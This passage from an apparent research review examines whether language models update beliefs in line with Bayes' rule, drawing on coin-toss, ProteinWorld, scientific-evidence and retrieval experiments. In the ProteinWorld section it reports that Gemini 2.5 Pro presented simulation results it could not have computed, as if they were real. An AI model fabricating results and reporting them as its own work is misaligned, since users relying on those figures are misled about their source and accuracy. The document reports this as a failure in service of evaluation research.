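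How much weight a report deserves depends on how much one trusts its source. On the question about 100 tosses, only Qwen3-32B both gave less credence to an inaccurate source at the start and dropped the source's claim once the tosses contradicted it, as a Bayesian would. No model departed from an instruction on that question, which is reasonable if the instruction says to ignore the evidence.

The position of the new tosses also made a large difference. In the experiments above, they appeared on a separate line, under a heading that introduced them as new. When Li and colleagues instead put them at the end of a 64-toss record, on the same line, the slope of the continuation on the new tosses fell from 0.36 to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.76 to 0.18 in Qwen3.8-27B. The correct slope is 0.20 in both layouts. The new layout raised the weight of the record from 21 to 111 in Qwen3.8-27B, so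 at least part of the low weight in the first layout came from the model overreacting to tosses on a separate line.

### Written reasoning restores the weight

Three of the open models, Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.5-122B, gave nearly correct weights when they reasoned in writing before answering. A record or a summary of 64 tosses was then worth 58 to 67 new tosses, and a record or a summary of 16 was worth 15 to 16. In at least 94% of its written reasoning, each model added the old counts to the new ones and calculated its answer from the total.

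Even with accurate weights, predictions could still be wrong because the models sometimes miscounted. After a record of 64 tosses, 64% to 79% of the answers matched the true combined counts, compared with 94% to 99% after a summary. When a model wrote down a wrong count, its answer nearly always matched that count, as in 179 of 183 such cases for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3-32B once counted 26 heads instead of 27, which changed its answer from 42% to 41%. The models also used more than twice as many reasoning tokens for a record as for its summary.

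Li and colleagues tested three proprietary models through their written replies:

- GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning switched off, gave a record of 64 tosses a weight of 67 or 72, depending on the question, but gave its summary only 49 or 39.
- Gemini 4 Argon, also with reasoning switched off, gave both forms weights between 58 and 64.
- Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight of 66. Users can't switch off its reasoning, and it reasoned before 98% of its answers.

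So not every current model weights evidence poorly. Gemini 4 Argon is the clearest exception, because it used reasoning tokens on only 5% of prompts. But we can't tell from its replies whether it did some other computation before answering. We also don't know whether size, training or something else made the difference, because the companies have not published those details. The comparison with the table of open models is inexact too, because these replies came from a different prompt. With that prompt, Qwen3-235B gave a record a weight of 16 and a summary a weight of 44 when asked about the next toss.

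### Do models keep a count?

When a transformer processes a token, its attention layers draw on the activations at earlier positions. A model could use these activations to keep a running count of the tosses and store the total near the end of the record. It could also store no total and go back over the tosses whenever it has to answer. Li and colleagues argue for the second account, in which the weight of a belief is whatever the model recovers from the text when it answers.

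Li and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B process all 64 tosses normally, then blocked every later position from attending to the first 48. The weight of the record fell from 14.4 observations to 4.2, and the slope for its content fell to about a third of its original value. This happened even though the last sixteen tosses had already drawn on the hidden ones, so a running count stored there could still have reached the answer. An unaltered record of sixteen tosses had a weight of 6.6 observations. Hiding only the first sixteen of the 64 tosses changed neither the weight nor the slope.

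In a second test, Li and colleagues checked whether the model stores the count at the end of the record. They copied the activations at the last one or four positions of a 64-toss record into the same positions of an 8-toss record, in a band of middle layers. In Qwen3.8-27B, the short record was then worth 2.1 observations with one position copied and 1.8 with four, compared with 2.0 after a control copy and 21 for the long record. They also added the average difference between long-record and short-record activations to the short-record activations, but this did not raise the weight towards that of a long record either.

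The third test used activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its output. The vector was the average difference in activations between records with 75% heads and records with 25%. Li and colleagues added it once, at the last few tosses of a sixteen-toss record. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, this changed the continuation about as much as a real difference in the tosses would have, and in one setting more. But after sixteen new tosses, at most 12% of the steering effect remained in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42% and 43% of the effect of real tosses. A passage of the same length about a town library did not remove the steering effect, so the new evidence removed it, rather than the extra text.

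These results fit the re-reading account, but they don't prove it. The hiding test reduced content and weight together, so it can't rule out a separate store of weight. The copying test would have missed a count that the model keeps at earlier positions or in other layers. Steering also worked differently in Qwen3.8-27B, which kept 34% to 61% of the added effect after sixteen tosses, more than the 29% it kept of a real record. Three of every four layers in that model pass forward a running state instead of attending to earlier positions. This might explain the difference, but no comparable model without such layers gave a usable result.

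Li and colleagues wrote down seven predictions before running the models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. The predictions that the question and the form of the evidence would affect its weight held in five of six cases. More specific predictions, such as that a summary's weight would grow less than its count, held in only three of the eight cases that allowed a test. There is therefore better evidence that weight depends on form and wording in general than there is for any particular pattern.

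### How examples add up in log-odds

Examples can also gradually shift a model's belief toward one hypothesis and away from another. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* by giving Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers that all followed a single pattern. They chose patterns to which the model initially assigned low probability.

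They tracked the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that the model would follow the pattern divided by the probability that it wouldn't. Because log Bayes factors add up, equally informative and independent examples should each raise the log-odds by the same amount. The model's behaviour instead fitted

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+s+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $b$ represents the prior, $s$ is a constant shift from steering, $N$ is the number of examples and $\gamma$ sets the scale. The correlation with behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit was 0.98. These were average probabilities, so the formula may describe individual answers less well.

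When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, the hundredth example would add only about a twentieth as much as the first. This discounting may be reasonable, because a reader who suspects that the examples overlap should also discount the later ones. Unlike the forgetting that Gupta and colleagues found with coins, it doesn't cap the total evidence, because $N^{1-\alpha}$ grows without limit, though ever more slowly.

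The formula also implies that new evidence can change equal probabilities by different amounts. With $b=-3$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\alpha=0.5$ and natural logarithms, a model is at 50% after 36 examples, and so is a model with a steering shift of 2 after only 4. After 28 more examples, the first reaches 73% and the second 86%. The steering here stays on throughout, unlike the single addition that new tosses undid in the two smaller models.

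### Summaries that replace a record

AI assistants often save space in long conversations by replacing earlier text with a summary. Suppose an assistant has logged 64 deliveries from a supplier, 48 of them on time, and keeps only those totals. Four of the next 16 deliveries are on time. If the assistant gives the summary its correct weight, it should estimate a 65% chance that the next delivery will be on time, leaving aside the small effect of a prior. If it treats the summary as only 9 observations, its estimate will be 43%, and if it treats the summary as 151, its estimate will be 70%. In all three cases, the assistant would have said 75% before the new deliveries, so checking its estimate then would not reveal an incorrect weight.

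Li and colleagues tested models with coins rather than a memory system in actual use, so the size of this problem in practice is unknown. But because some models gave summaries too much weight and others too little, no single correction would work for all of them. A developer could instead test a summary by adding the same new evidence to it and to the full record, then comparing the answers. The summary should also include the counts, because the model may need to write out the combined totals before it answers, and it can't do that if the summary says only that the supplier is "usually on time."

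## Do stated probabilities move as far as the evidence warrants?

When a prompt specifies the prior and the likelihoods, an experimenter can calculate the exact posterior and compare it with the probability a model states. The stated probability can move in the wrong direction, too little or too far.

Suppose Anna Reuter grew up in either Linz or Graz, and a letter is four times as probable if she grew up in Linz as if she grew up in Graz. A reader who updates correctly on the letter multiplies the odds of Linz by 4. The table compares this reader with others who multiply the odds by 2 (half the log Bayes factor), multiply them by 16 (twice the log Bayes factor) or divide them by 4.

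| Update | Linz, starting from 50% | Entropy (bits) | Linz, starting from 20% | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 0.72 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Too little | 67% | 0.92 | 33% | 0.92 |
| Too far | 94% | 0.32 | 80% | 0.72 |
| Wrong way | 20% | 0.72 | 6% | 0.32 |

If the reader starts at 50%, moving too little leaves too much uncertainty, and moving too far leaves too little. The reader who moves the wrong way ends with the correct amount of uncertainty but favours the wrong town. If the reader starts out favouring Graz, the letter should bring the two towns to 50% each, so moving too little, too far or the wrong way leaves too little uncertainty.

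### Bets that lose whatever happens

Filbry and colleagues checked whether models' stated probabilities obey the rules of probability before comparing them with exact posteriors. They looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that each seem fair given the bettor's own probabilities but together guarantee a loss. In separate chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that someone else would. At those prices, buying a bet that pays \$1 on each outcome would cost \$1.05 and return \$1.

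The tests covered three rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation must total 100%, a narrower event can't be more probable than a wider one that includes it, and rewording a question mustn't change the answer. Gemini broke the second rule when it gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas by the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that Russia would control at least 75%.

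Filbry and colleagues tested three models on 30 such scenarios. When they asked the related questions in separate chats, most models broke each rule in more than half of the scenarios. When they asked the questions in a single chat, violations fell to 10% for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

The first result probably overstates the problem. The count included any deviation, however small, and the models sampled their answers at random, so chance differences between chats could break the first and third rules. The second result concerns only a minimum requirement. In a single chat, the model's earlier answer is in its context, so it can subtract that answer from 100%. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass all three tests.

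### Twenty questions and invented proteins

Filbry and colleagues then tested updating with two tasks. In one, 20 Questions, the model tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. No exact posterior exists for all animals, so they built one from the model's own judgements. They asked the model how probable "yes" would be for each candidate animal on each question, and multiplied the results. They compared this posterior with the probabilities the model gave after seeing all the questions and answers together. A model can therefore score perfectly while being wrong about animals, as long as its probabilities are consistent with each other.

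In the other task, ProteinWorld, the model's probabilities can be compared with a posterior computed independently of the model. Each world contains eight invented classes of protein and six experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of every attribute in each class, and how each experiment's results depend on those attributes. The model chooses experiments one at a time and states a probability for every class after each result. Because the names and numbers are new, the model can't recall the answers from its training text. In the simple version, a formula gives the exact posterior. In the hard version, the attributes depend on one another and the posterior has no exact formula, so Filbry and colleagues approximated it by simulation.

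They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and the posterior given the same results. They also ran an ideal Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments, and recorded how much more probability this agent gave to the right answer.

When run without reasoning, all five open models tested diverged from the correct posterior after a few results. By the end, each model gave the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points below the ideal agent's, on both 20 Questions and the simple version of ProteinWorld. The gap reflects both poor updating and the poor choice of experiments that results from it.

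Three of the models could also reason in writing before answering. With reasoning, their divergence on simple ProteinWorld stayed close to zero however many results they saw, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. Reasoning also helped on 20 Questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But on 20 Questions the researchers used token probabilities for the models without reasoning and stated probabilities for the models with it, so some of the improvement may come from the change in measurement. The ProteinWorld comparison is fairer because it used stated probabilities both with and without reasoning.

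### Errors in both directions

Divergence measures the size of an error but not whether the model was overconfident or underconfident. Two worked cases from the study show both kinds of error. In the first, four proteins start out equally probable. A single measurement is about 29 times as likely under Xylocorein as under Nebulase, and it practically rules out the other two. The correct posterior is 97% for Xylocorein and 3% for Nebulase. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B gave 64% and 36%. It favoured the right protein and eliminated the right two, but it treated a Bayes factor of 29 as if it were 1.8. Entropy fell from 2 bits to 0.94, when it should have fallen to 0.21. With reasoning, the model gave the exact posterior.

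The second case comes from the hard version. Four other proteins are equally probable at first, and Gemini 2.5 Pro sees the results of two experiments:

| | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct posterior | 36% | 22% | 16% | 26% | 1.94 |
| Reasoning only | 10% | 1% | 4% | 85% | 0.79 |
| Reasoning, told not to simulate | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0.99 |
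| Reasoning and code | 37% | 21% | 15% | 27% | 1.92 |

The two results were weak evidence and should have reduced uncertainty by only 0.06 bits. Using reasoning alone, Gemini reduced its uncertainty by 1.2 bits and assigned 85% probability to a protein when the evidence supported only 26%. In its reasoning, Gemini set up the problem correctly and noted that it needed a simulation. It then reported simulation output, although it had no way to run a simulation.

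When the researchers told Gemini not to simulate, it reasoned from the average attributes of each protein and ignored how widely those attributes vary. It assigned zero probability to two proteins that should have had a combined 42%, and no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. Once it could run Python, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein, and its answers came within 1.5 percentage points of the posterior. Across all the hard runs, using code brought both the divergence and the gap to the ideal agent close to zero.

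Neither case shows a general tendency. Filbry and colleagues say that newer models without reasoning often picked the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability. The weaker models did no better than guessing.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

Most evidence doesn't come with likelihoods attached, but an experimenter can ask the model for them. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, did this with the token probabilities of base models, which have had no instruction tuning. In one of their examples, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen, and the evidence is the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." For two such options $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, Bayes' rule requires

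$$\underbrace{\log\frac{P(c_1\mid x)}{P(c_2\mid x)}-\log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}}_{\text{observed update}}=\underbrace{\log\frac{P(x\mid c_1)}{P(x\mid c_2)}}_{\text{expected update}}$$

The researchers separately measured the probability the model assigns to each name with and without the evidence, and the probability it assigns to the evidence after each name. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the observed and expected updates, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and preceding conversation.

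| Model family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope of observed on expected updates | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 64% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 68% |
| Llama 3 | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 74% |
| Llama 3 | 8 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 15 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 76% |

The coefficient rose with model size, and its correlation with the logarithm of parameter count was 0.906. It also rose with scores on four of six common benchmarks. But the largest models tested have about 15 billion parameters, and none had any training beyond the first stage, so the trend may not extend to the models people use.

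A high coefficient doesn't show that updates are the right size, because multiplying every update by the same positive constant doesn't change the correlation. A model would score a perfect 1 even if all its log-odds updates were a tenth of the correct size, or ten times it. The slope does depend on size, and it was below 0.5 for every model in the table. At a slope of 0.46, a letter with a Bayes factor of 17 would move the model only as far as a Bayes factor of 3.7 should. Imran and colleagues couldn't fully explain the low slopes, but suspect they are related to the evidence sentences being much less probable than the short names.

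Noise may account for part of the low slope. If the slope comes from an ordinary least-squares fit, it equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of observed updates to the spread of expected updates. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, observed updates would then be about 62% as spread out as expected ones, and scatter would account for the rest of the shortfall. The expected updates also come from the model, so a model that badly misjudged what the sentence about social observers implies could still score 1 if it misjudged it the same way in both directions.

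### Sixteen experimental results

Scientists usually have to judge for themselves how strong the evidence is. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a test from published data on how drugs affect cancer cells, which genes those cells need to survive, and which genetic variants are associated with which human traits. Each case states a hypothesis, such as that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a certain cell line. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments, but never the result that settles the question, and then states the probability that the hypothesis is true.

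They measured how far the 16 results moved each model's log-odds towards the truth, in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of a Bayes factor). The table also shows the probability that the average movement would produce from a starting point of 50%.

| Model | Average movement towards the truth (decibans) | Equivalent Bayes factor | A 50% belief would reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 4.37 | 2.7 | 73% |
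| Classifier that Igoe and colleagues trained from Qwen3 | 3.65 | 2.3 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5, with reasoning | 1.39 | 1.4 | 58% |

Qwen3 without reasoning moved its stated probabilities furthest, about three times as far as the model that moved least, but it also made the least accurate forecasts. The distance alone doesn't show which model moved them by the right amount, because nobody knows the exact posterior for these hypotheses.

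Igoe and colleagues therefore used the outcomes as the standard. They grouped updates by size and, among cases with similar starting beliefs, checked how much more often the hypothesis turned out to be true after a large upward update than after almost no update. If updates are calibrated, one that multiplies the stated odds by 4 should also mark a group of cases in which the actual odds are 4 times higher. They summarised the relation as a slope, which is 1 for calibrated updates and below 1 for updates that are too large. (In the work of Imran and colleagues a slope below 1 means the opposite, because there the model's own movement is on the vertical axis.)

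Every model's slope was below 1, meaning that its log-odds updates were too large. Qwen3 without reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The best trained model had a slope of 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both with high reasoning effort, fell between the two. Claude Opus 5 moved the least overall even though its individual updates were too large, which is possible because large steps up and down can cancel out.

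The slopes probably exaggerate the overreaction. Each stated probability was a single random sample, so some of the apparent updating is just chance variation between samples, which is unrelated to the outcomes. But this variation can't fully explain the low slopes, because the trained classifier gives the same answer every time and its slope was still only 0.41.

The models usually updated in the right direction. On average, every model raised its probability after supporting results, lowered it after opposing ones and barely changed it after inconclusive ones. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had average Brier scores of 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. Igoe and colleagues call both models underconfident, meaning that they gave the hypotheses too little probability. A model that is underconfident in this sense can still be too certain. If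 it says 10% when 40% of such hypotheses are true, its entropy is too low.

### Updating over a long interaction

A model's updates can also get worse as an interaction continues. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open models play repeated games against an opponent whose type the models had to infer, as well as a form of poker and a game about finding a hidden player. The researchers measured the models' beliefs by asking for them directly and by training simple classifiers, called probes, to recover the hidden facts from the models' internal activity. A probe shows what information is present in that activity, which is different from both stated uncertainty and the implicit uncertainty in token probabilities.

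The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient fell over time for both readouts. The probe-based updates started much closer to Bayes' rule than the stated ones but deteriorated more, with their coefficient falling below half its starting value by round 10 of the repeated games and by turn 3 of the other two. In the repeated games, the slope for Llama 3.1 70B fell from about 1 to below 1, meaning its updates were about the right size at first and later too small.

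A Bayesian's updates should not shrink over the rounds here. They would for a coin of unknown bias, where each new toss counts for less. If one type of opponent plays action A 80% of the time and the other 40%, every A doubles the odds of the first type, whether it comes in round 1 or round 15. The models' updates may shrink because the models track the share of A's so far, which changes less with each new action, but this is a conjecture.

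### The model's earlier answer and contrary advice

During an interaction, the model's own answers also accumulate in the prompt. They contain no new evidence, so they shouldn't affect a Bayesian's confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether they affect a language model's confidence in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then asked again with the first answer either shown or hidden, adding advice from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They measured confidence from rescaled token probabilities, so these results concern implicit uncertainty.

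Seeing its own answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on average. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see it and in 32.5% when it couldn't. In a separate test with easy questions, the model usually abandoned a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw.

When the first answer was hidden, supporting advice moved confidence 1.095 times as far as Bayes' rule requires, and opposing advice moved it 2.58 times as far. For example, if a model is 80% confident and a source with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 63%. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and the model would switch answers.

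The two biases can partly cancel out. After opposing advice, confidence in the first answer was on average 0.30 too low when that answer was hidden, but 0.086 too high when it was visible. An experimenter who always left the earlier answer in the prompt might therefore conclude that the model handled contradiction fairly well. In a later journal version, Kumaran and colleagues report both biases across a range of models, in reasoning tasks as well as factual questions.

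These numbers may not apply to the percentages a model states. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) found that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer, while stated confidence more closely reflects how ready the model is to commit to that answer. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports a result similar to the earlier numbers for models' own answers. Six models assigned up to 26% more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence without retraining.

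### Missing skill or missing working space

These errors could mean that language models can't update correctly, or that they can do so only when they write out the calculation. ProteinWorld is good evidence for the second explanation. Given the same prompt, the same Gemma model answered 64% without reasoning and the correct 97% with it. Its written reasoning listed the hypotheses, calculated each likelihood and applied Bayes' rule. The remaining mistakes in such traces were arithmetic errors or calculations that ran out of space. Written counts also restored the correct weight of a belief about a coin in some of the models that Li and colleagues tested.

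The same explanation extends to code. On the hard task, Gemini described the right method before it had any way to carry it out. But its reasoning did not prevent overconfidence, since it presented invented results as if it had calculated them.

But room to reason isn't always enough. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could reason at length about the biological evidence, and their updates were still too large. ProteinWorld prompts supply every likelihood, so the model only has to combine them. With a list of real experiments, the model has to estimate how much more probable each result would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Written reasoning helps with combining likelihoods, but if the model has misjudged them, correct arithmetic will still give the wrong posterior.

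Models' need to write out their work therefore explains most of their failures on fully specified problems, but not their failures on evidence whose strength they have to judge. Filbry and colleagues are right that models that can reason and use code can already perform difficult updates, but their experiments don't show that these models can estimate the likelihoods in a real scientific dispute.

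### Teaching models to update

Training can improve these estimates. Igoe and colleagues trained versions of Qwen3-30B on outcomes. After each case, the model got a reward of $1-(p-\theta)^2$, where $p$ is its stated probability and $\theta$ is 1 if the hypothesis was true and 0 if it wasn't. If such hypotheses are true with probability $q$, the average reward is

$$1-q(1-p)^2-(1-q)p^2$$

which is highest when $p=q$. The model therefore does best by stating the probability that the evidence supports, without anyone having to calculate that probability for it.

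After training, the version that answers without reasoning had a Brier score of 0.193, down from 0.334, and its updates had a slope of 0.89, statistically indistinguishable from 1. The version that reasons first had a slightly worse Brier score of 0.207. So a model can learn to make updates of about the right size without writing out its reasoning, at least for kinds of evidence it has practised on. However, the slope leaves out steps at which the stated probability didn't change, and these made up 68% of the steps for the version that answers without reasoning.

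Rewarding good forecasts doesn't guarantee good updates. The trained classifier had the best Brier score, 0.177, but its individual updates were more than twice as large as the outcomes justified (a slope of 0.41). When Igoe and colleagues gave it one supporting and one opposing result together, the combined effect differed from the sum of the separate effects by 4.16 decibans, a factor of 2.6 in the odds.

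Another method is to train a language model to reproduce the predictions of a Bayesian model. Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, and concluded that language models can learn reasoning skills from examples and apply them in new domains. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* illustrates the problem with personal recommendations, where a model should gradually infer what a user wants from the user's choices. Without special training, models often relied on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. Imitation requires a Bayesian model to copy, so it suits problems that someone can specify in full. Training on outcomes does not need one, but it does need many cases with known answers. Igoe and colleagues used 32,000 in each field.

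They also trained the classifier on two of the three fields and tested it on the third, to see how well such training carries over to a new subject. It kept 70% of the full model's Brier performance when the new field was drug effects, but only 26% when it was human genetics. The classifier's calibration carried over, but its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. Even the calibration may have depended on the test's design, because exactly half of the hypotheses were true in every field.

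## Supporting, irrelevant and misleading documents

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose evidence that was relevant to the question. In everyday use, a search program often chooses the evidence. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the program searches a collection such as Wikipedia for passages related to the question and adds the best matches to the prompt before the language model answers. A search can return a passage that settles the question, one that only shares some words with it, or one that is false. A model's uncertainty should respond differently to each.

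### Five axioms for a trustworthy document

Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, proposed five axioms for how a model's uncertainty should change when it is given a document. Each is based on comparing the model's answers to a question with and without the document in the prompt. For example, a model asked for the name of Manchester United's stadium may correctly answer "Old Trafford" or wrongly answer "Wembley Stadium". A document that names Old Trafford supports the right answer and contradicts the wrong one.

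| The model's answer | The document | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Supports it | Fall |
| Stays the same | Contradicts it | Rise |
| Changes | Supports the new answer and contradicts the old | Fall |
| Changes | Supports the old answer and contradicts the new | Rise |
| Stays the same | Has no bearing on it | Stay about the same |

In stating the axioms, Soudani and colleagues assume that the document is true and doesn't contradict itself. They derive the two axioms about changed answers from the further assumption that a wrong answer always comes with more uncertainty than a right one. They present the other three as intuitive.

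A forecaster can judge the evidence correctly and still be less uncertain about some wrong answers than about some right ones. A well-calibrated forecaster who is 90% sure of each of 100 answers will get about ten of them wrong, and will also get many answers right while being only 60% sure of them.

### Where sound updating breaks the axioms

A reader may not know that a document is true. A reader who did know would always adopt the answer the document supports, and would never keep or adopt one it contradicts, so the two axioms that require uncertainty to rise would never apply. Under these axioms, a model that has already gone wrong should at least become less sure. That would be a useful warning to its users, but it doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

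Most readers can only judge that a document is probably true, and in that case correct updating can violate the axioms. Suppose a reader gives a 90% probability that Anna Reuter grew up in Graz and 10% that she grew up in Linz. The reader then sees a letter from her father that is 17 times as probable if she grew up in Linz as if she grew up in Graz, which raises the probability of Linz to 65%. Under the axioms, uncertainty should have fallen, because the reader's answer changed to the one the document supports, but the entropy correctly rose from 0.47 bits to 0.93.

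Uncertainty can also fall when a reader keeps an answer that the document contradicts. Suppose the reader gives Salzburg 50%, Linz 30%, and Graz and Villach 10% each. The document reports a weak rumour that the answer is Linz, and such a rumour is 1.5 times as probable if the answer is Linz as it is if the answer is any other town. The probabilities become 43%, 39%, 9% and 9%. Salzburg is still the best answer and the reader is less sure of it, but the entropy over the four towns has dropped slightly, from 1.69 bits to 1.66, because Graz and Villach also became less probable. Whether the axiom holds therefore depends on whether we measure confidence in the answer or the spread over all answers. Most of the measures that Soudani and colleagues tested are based on the spread.

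The safest axiom covers the case where the document supports the answer and the answer stays the same. If the reader already thought that answer most likely, and the document favours it equally over every rival, entropy must fall unless it was already zero.

The axiom for irrelevant documents agrees with Bayes' rule, since a Bayes factor of 1 changes nothing. But the result of a search can be informative even when the passages it returns are not. If a search of a complete register of Linz residents returns only pages about other families, that is evidence against Linz, even though none of the pages mentions Reuter. None of the axioms allows for a source that might be dishonest, whose report can rightly widen a set of probabilities.

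### Predictive entropy with a right document and a random one

Soudani and colleagues tested two small models that are now old, Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, on three sets of factual questions. Natural Questions comes from Google searches, TriviaQA from quizzes, and PopQA includes many questions about little-known people and things. For each question they sampled ten answers and computed several measures of implicit uncertainty. The simplest is predictive entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability of each sampled answer $r_b$ given the prompt $x$:

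$$\mathrm{PE}(x)=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\ln P(r_b\mid x)$$

The prompt contained no document, a passage drawn at random from the collection, or the right document.

| Model and questions | No document | Random passage | Right document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2, PopQA | 1.29 | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Llama2, Natural Questions | 1.98 | 1.92 | 1.19 |
| Llama2, TriviaQA | 1.14 | 1.42 | 0.96 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 1.51 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
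| Mistral, Natural Questions | 1.98 | 1.28 | 1.32 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.74 |

On PopQA, the right document reduced predictive entropy by about three quarters for Llama2 and two thirds for Mistral. A random passage should not have reduced it at all, but did so by 14% for Llama2 and 38% for Mistral. On Natural Questions, Mistral's uncertainty was slightly lower after a random passage than after the right one. Soudani and colleagues conclude that these uncertainty measures fall whenever a document is present, relevant or not. Their TriviaQA results are an exception, since predictive entropy rose after a random passage in both models.

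Another of their measures approximates the number of different meanings among the ten answers. For Mistral on PopQA, it fell from 4.18 to 1.08 with either the right document or a random passage. With the random passage, the model may have given the same unhelpful reply each time, such as that the document didn't contain the answer, which the measure would count as agreement.

The prompts may account for part of the fall. Prompts with a document also told the model to answer in at most 10 tokens, while the prompt without a document set no such limit. Predictive entropy adds up the surprise of every token, so shorter answers tend to score lower. Comparing the right document with the random passage is fairer, because both came with the same instructions. The right document gave the lower predictive entropy in five of the six rows, by between 0.34 and 0.77. Relevance therefore did matter, though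 we can't tell from the table how much of the effect of a random passage came from the passage itself.

### Testing the axioms

In their main test of the four axioms about support and contradiction, Soudani and colleagues treated the document as supporting every answer that matched the known correct one and contradicting every other answer, without checking what the document said. This is reasonable for the right document, but less so for passages from a search engine, which may not address the question or may be mistaken about it. If a mistaken passage leads the model to a wrong answer, the test requires uncertainty to rise, even though the answer agrees with the evidence the model was given.

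The figures for Llama2 on PopQA with the right document show the general pattern:

| Answer without the document, then with it | Predictive entropy | Required change |
|---|---|---|
| Right, then the same | 1.24 to 0.34 | Fall |
| Wrong, then the same | 1.08 to 0.60 | Rise |
| Wrong, then right | 1.34 to 0.27 | Fall |
| Right, then wrong | 1.25 to 0.46 | Rise |

Uncertainty fell in every row. The two falls that break the axioms were not statistically significant for predictive entropy, but several other measures fell significantly when the answer went from right to wrong. The results again differed on TriviaQA, where Llama2's predictive entropy rose from 1.03 to 1.40, as the axiom requires, when the model was given the right document and changed to a wrong answer.

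Soudani and colleagues also ran a version in which a classifier compared each answer with the document's text. The results were similar, but the classifier counted a document with no bearing on an answer as supporting it.

The test for irrelevant documents used random passages and included only questions on which the answer stayed the same. On these questions, Llama2's predictive entropy on PopQA rose slightly, from 0.897 to 0.909, although its average over all questions had fallen from 1.29 to 1.11. The two results are compatible because they cover different sets of questions. When a random passage leaves the answer unchanged, the model was usually fairly sure of that answer already, as the low starting value of 0.897 indicates, so its uncertainty had less room to fall. The overall drop must therefore have come from questions on which the answer changed.

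On TriviaQA, the unchanged answers also started out less uncertain than average, and predictive entropy rose in both models. But this explanation doesn't apply to Natural Questions, where the unchanged answers started out slightly more uncertain than average. Predictive entropy there rose from 2.07 to 2.25 in Llama2 and fell from 2.23 to 1.78 in Mistral.

Mistral counts as passing this test on PopQA because none of its changes was statistically significant. But one measure of spread rose from 0.06 to 0.36. The fact that a rise this large was not significant suggests that there were few cases, and the result isn't good evidence that uncertainty stayed the same.

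### Irrelevant evidence that lowered confidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that models were usually less confident when given irrelevant evidence than when given none. They tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o on science questions (SciQ), TriviaQA and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For irrelevant evidence, they used the explanation for another question in the same dataset. Their three measures of confidence were the probability the model stated, the token probability of its answer, and the share of sampled answers that agreed with the most common one.

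| Model and questions | Stated: none, irrelevant | Token: none, irrelevant | Sampled: none, irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, SciQ | .85, .71 | .67, .59 | .87, .80 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | .83, .69 | .83, .70 | .92, .82 |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | .74, .77 | .22, .17 | .42, .38 |
| GPT-4o, SciQ | .93, .86 | .62, .57 | .87, .85 |
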